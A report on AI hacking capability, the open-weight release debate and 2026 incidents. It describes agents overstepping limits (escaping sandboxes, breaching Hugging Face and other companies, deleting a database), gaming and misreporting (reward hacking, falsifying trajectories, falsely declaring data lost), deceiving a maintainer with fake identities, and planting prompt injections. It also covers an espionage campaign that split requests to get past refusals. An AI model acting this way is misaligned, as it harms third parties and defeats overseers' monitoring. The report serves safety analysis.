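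Z.ai says it worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 open-source projects. When it launched GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws, about 2%, and was keeping most of the rest secret while it notified the projects. A flaw may remain unrepaired for months after it is found, and an attacker with the same model can find it in that time.

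Closed models can also help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that Anthropic selected used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never be invited to take part, though they can download GLM-5.3 like anyone else.

Independent research also depends on access to weights. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for safety research that requires examining a model's internals. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran its own copy, so Z.ai could not alter the model during the evaluation or see the private test questions. Outside researchers who test a closed model normally have to trust that the developer is giving them the same model as everyone else.

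### The argument over release

Z.ai acknowledged the risk before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave vetted security partners access during that time. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service, where the company could monitor and block them. A staged release like this can reveal problems that the company can still fix before the weights are public.

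Two weeks is short, though, for the work defenders have to do. Most of their preparation time comes from the lag between closed and open models. If closed models reach an ability four months before open ones, organisations with access to the closed models have those four months to find and fix flaws. AISI bases its advice on this and warns that the window is short.

Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including future successors to GLM-5.3, and wants developers to put safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on free competitors, but its assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities broadly agrees with CAISI's, so the case for testing doesn't depend only on Anthropic's claims.

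AISI takes no general position for or against open release. It says that the benefits are real and that no current method guarantees safety, but that combining measures could reduce the risk substantially. These measures cover how developers train, safeguard and audit models, and who gets access to them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needs more safety testing and stronger checks, and that he expects its leading laboratories to introduce them.

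Much of the dispute is over how much a release adds to what attackers already have. An open model that is four months behind is of little use to a criminal who can get around a closed model's safeguards, but of great use to one who can't. Anthropic's tests suggest that simple techniques for getting around safeguards no longer work on Claude, which makes open-weight models more attractive to attackers. As closed models become harder to misuse, each open release adds more to the danger, even if the lag stays the same.

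The other main dispute is whether attackers or defenders benefit first from a release. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and can start on the day of release, while defenders have to find many flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes. But defenders can scan their own source code, which outsiders often can't see. The benchmarks and simulated networks don't settle this, because they test one agent at a time and include no defender using the same model.

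There is a case for delaying release when the evidence is unclear, because a company can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Delay does harm defenders who have no access to closed models, though two weeks would harm them very little. A delay of several months would give others more time to repair their systems, but it would leave those defenders without the tools that better-connected organisations already had.

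## What recorded incidents show

In late July 2026, three organisations found that agents they were testing had acted against real computers and real people. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found three breaches on 24 July, and AISI found another case on 28 July. In every case, the agents had a hacking exercise to solve and went beyond it.

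The recorded incidents are mostly cases of unauthorised action, one of the four routes to harm, although some look more like accidents on a closer reading. Staged tests leave open whether an agent would do the same thing to a real target, and these incidents show that some have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack on it. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

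The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package store. They got out through previously unknown flaws in that store, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the programs that serve Hugging Face's data sets. They also took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

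Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later and reported it to law enforcement, but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, triggered by different agent activity inside OpenAI's network. An investigation connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack only the next day.

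OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

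### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could do. Across all of OpenAI's attempts, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of the flaws probably can't be turned into an attack at all. These 198 tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about

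(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. A broken task in OSWorld or Terminal-Bench distorts a score. In ExploitGym, broken tasks also gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way out.

OpenAI says the agents chose Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that proves a task is solved. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their trajectories and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

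The second account is more convincing, because a solution would be of little use to an agent that had already concluded its task was impossible. Under either account, the agent was reward hacking, and this led to a real break-in.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. An agent can know that it has no permission and still avoid needless damage. Even so, Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder in its live systems.

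### Two months of warnings

The agents had been testing the limits of their environment since May:

| Date (2026) | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that needed web documents it could not reach tried to get online through the package store, and failed | The report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Agents got online through the package store | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
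| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network, which set off an alert | Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package store, and responders found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand how important the messages between agents were.

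A capability score could have shown that the models were skilled attackers, but that is only part of this warning, because cyber ranges usually test one agent at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy range on its own. At Hugging Face, when one agent found a password or a working attack, it would post it, and hundreds of others could build on it.

A safety test with a blocked task and a tempting target nearby would have been more useful, but OpenAI built one only after the incident. When OpenAI went back through its training records, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some had earned rewards for it.

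OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness of its commercial coding product cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them knowing what had happened. The results still suggest that a harness with explicit limits can greatly improve safety, even though the harness barely affected safety failures on ShellBench.

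### Agents that altered the record

Investigators need the trajectories to reconstruct an incident, and some of the agents tampered with theirs. These agents developed a way to make the record show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 trajectories, or roughly 7%. All the cases they found were small trials, such as a command that printed a different word from the one it should have. They warn that more elaborate tampering would have been harder to spot.

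OpenAI reported that no attempt it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be correct if those logs are separate from the trajectories the outside researchers received.

The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. They also did not edit their reasoning, which often described the cheating openly. That made the investigation possible, but other models may not behave the same way. An agent that can rewrite its trajectory could also get past the judge that checks Terminal-Bench runs for cheating.

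### Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

All the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

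| Model | What it reached | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Passwords taken, and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | The agent realised the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry of Python software, where it published a malicious package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used passwords stolen from a security company to go further | The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
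| Internal research model | One company's web application, after the agent had scanned about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access | The agent concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic regards these breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the agents had received false information about where they were. This fairly describes much of what happened, since an agent told to attack a simulated company has some reason to attack a company it finds with the right name.

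The explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7. In all four runs it recognised that it had reached a real system, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the attack would not be real, partly because the machine's clock showed 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

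Only the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but cautions that three unplanned cases don't establish a trend.

In these breaches, the agents exploited weak passwords and pages that required no password. Much less capable agents could have used the same basic techniques, so a high capability score would have been a poor predictor of the breaches. A safety test could have helped if it had given an agent growing evidence that its target was real and recorded when the agent stopped. But no test of the model would have revealed the open connection. Someone had to check the network, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had done so thoroughly enough.

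### An agent that invented people

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools while they attacked a simulated network. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across ten runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, some of them malicious.

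The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and shut down the tests within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

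Impossible tasks also contributed here. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its assignment. Other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior.

A range score would have shown AISI that Mythos 5 was good at attacking networks, but it would not have measured the skill that mattered most, deceiving a person. Terminal benchmarks don't include a stranger for an agent to deceive either. A safety test would have needed to simulate the outside world convincingly, as AISI did in September when it tested GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks on other people's software.

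In a milder episode, Kimi K3 looked up answers on GitHub through an internet connection its testers had not meant to provide, but it did not attack anyone, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

### Misuse: the 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The company closed the attackers' accounts and notified the affected organisations.

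A test that counted only complete, unaided attacks would have understated the risk. No model finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones until April 2026, so the models of autumn 2025 would probably have scored zero on it. But an agent could already do most of an attacker's work if people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Partial scores, or tests in which an expert guides the agent, would have been better evidence.

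Tests of obviously harmful requests would have been little help either, because the group had told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security company and split the operation into requests that each looked innocent. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

Anthropic could detect and stop the campaign only because the attackers were using its service, not an open-weight model on their own machines.

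### Accidents: a deleted database and an overloaded server

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, although he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

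The agent was able to delete the data because it could write and run database commands, an ability that terminal benchmarks measure. A benchmark would have reset the machine afterwards. A side-effect test could have revealed the risk if it had included an instruction to leave things alone and checked whether the agent obeyed. In a separate failure, the agent falsely declared the loss permanent without checking, much as agents on OSWorld 2.0 often declared work finished without adequate checks.

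OpenAI's agents also used the package store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, a week before they broke into Hugging Face. This was probably an accident, because they needed the store themselves. A test that gives each agent its own machine can't detect such a problem, because no single agent would have overloaded the store.

The security company that ran Mythos 5's package was also an accidental victim, since the agent had no information that the company existed. When an agent publishes something on the open internet, it can harm people whom neither the agent nor its user took into account.

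### Hijacking between agents

Humans usually write prompt injections, but in the AISI case an agent wrote hidden instructions and planted them where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. This was one of the attempts from which AISI found no harm.

Messages from one OpenAI agent similarly drew others away from their tasks. Some agents pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the incident. This was not quite hijacking, because the agents that joined in expected to benefit and had often started looking for ways to cheat before they read any message.

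Ordinary prompt-injection tests would miss an agent that accepts an honest offer from another copy of the same model. Companies that run many agents on shared systems would need a test in which one agent already misbehaves and the testers count how many others follow.

### What a known number of runs adds

Most incident reports describe what went wrong and leave out how often nothing did. Without that number, nobody can tell whether an incident is a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million event. AISI and Anthropic both published it:

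| Source | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

By number of runs, the problem in AISI's test was concentrated in one model, Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the evidence that Mythos 5 was worse is somewhat weaker than the 2% suggests.

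The count also limits what anyone can conclude from the models that did nothing wrong. If an agent misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 44 independent runs is (1 − p)^44. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 6.6%

so 44 clean runs are compatible with an average rate of more than one in twenty.

AISI's overall share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, probably mostly because the two organisations counted different things. All of AISI's agents had internet access, and AISI included failed attempts. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have got online and counted only successful break-ins. If, for example, only 600 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection and a reason to use it, the rate among those runs would be 1%.

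In the Hugging Face incident, the share of agents that attacked depends heavily on the denominator. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 700 that attacked were at most 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The lower figure is useful for estimating how often a test will go wrong, and the higher one for estimating what a company should expect once its agents have found one another.

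### Why 8.2% is not a rate for ordinary use

AISI's agents had been told to attack something, had open internet access and had no classifiers to stop them. Some also had a prompt that made the task seem impossible. An agent that files a company's expense claims normally meets none of these conditions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The 8.2% may be too high even for AISI's own tests, because the 122 runs were chosen after the alarm went off and come from the only evaluation where it did. AISI is auditing its older evaluations for similar behaviour, which should give a fairer figure.

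The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, since most tasks give an agent no reason to attack anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI say their commercial safeguards would have blocked or flagged most of what happened. But even a very low rate could produce many incidents, because ordinary use involves far more runs. Agents in ordinary use can also often reach things they couldn't in these tests, such as a user's email account or a company's live database. To estimate the rate, a developer would have to review a random sample of real runs and publish the number of runs reviewed and the number of violations found. It would also have to estimate how many violations the review missed, because a review that catches only half of them gives half the true rate.

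### Which incidents become public

An incident is recorded only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusion. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and it found them in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The cluster of reports that month therefore partly reflects the search, and doesn't show that such incidents began then.

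Ranking developers by number of known incidents would penalise those that investigate themselves most thoroughly and publish the results. Wijk and colleagues say they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it.

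Their investigation lasted six days and excluded several of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both questions and to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

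Public databases of incidents don't fill the gap, because they depend on press coverage. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, places the Kimi K3 test in the UK. Frontier Security ran the test, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes it as an American company. Counts of incidents by country based on such entries would be wrong.

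The record is thinnest for open-weight models. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions at least 20 studies that document deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control on its own, as agents at American companies had. The difference might be due to the models' abilities, how people use them, or incidents going undetected. OpenAI and Anthropic found their incidents by searching logs on systems they could access, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs from the copies that other people run.
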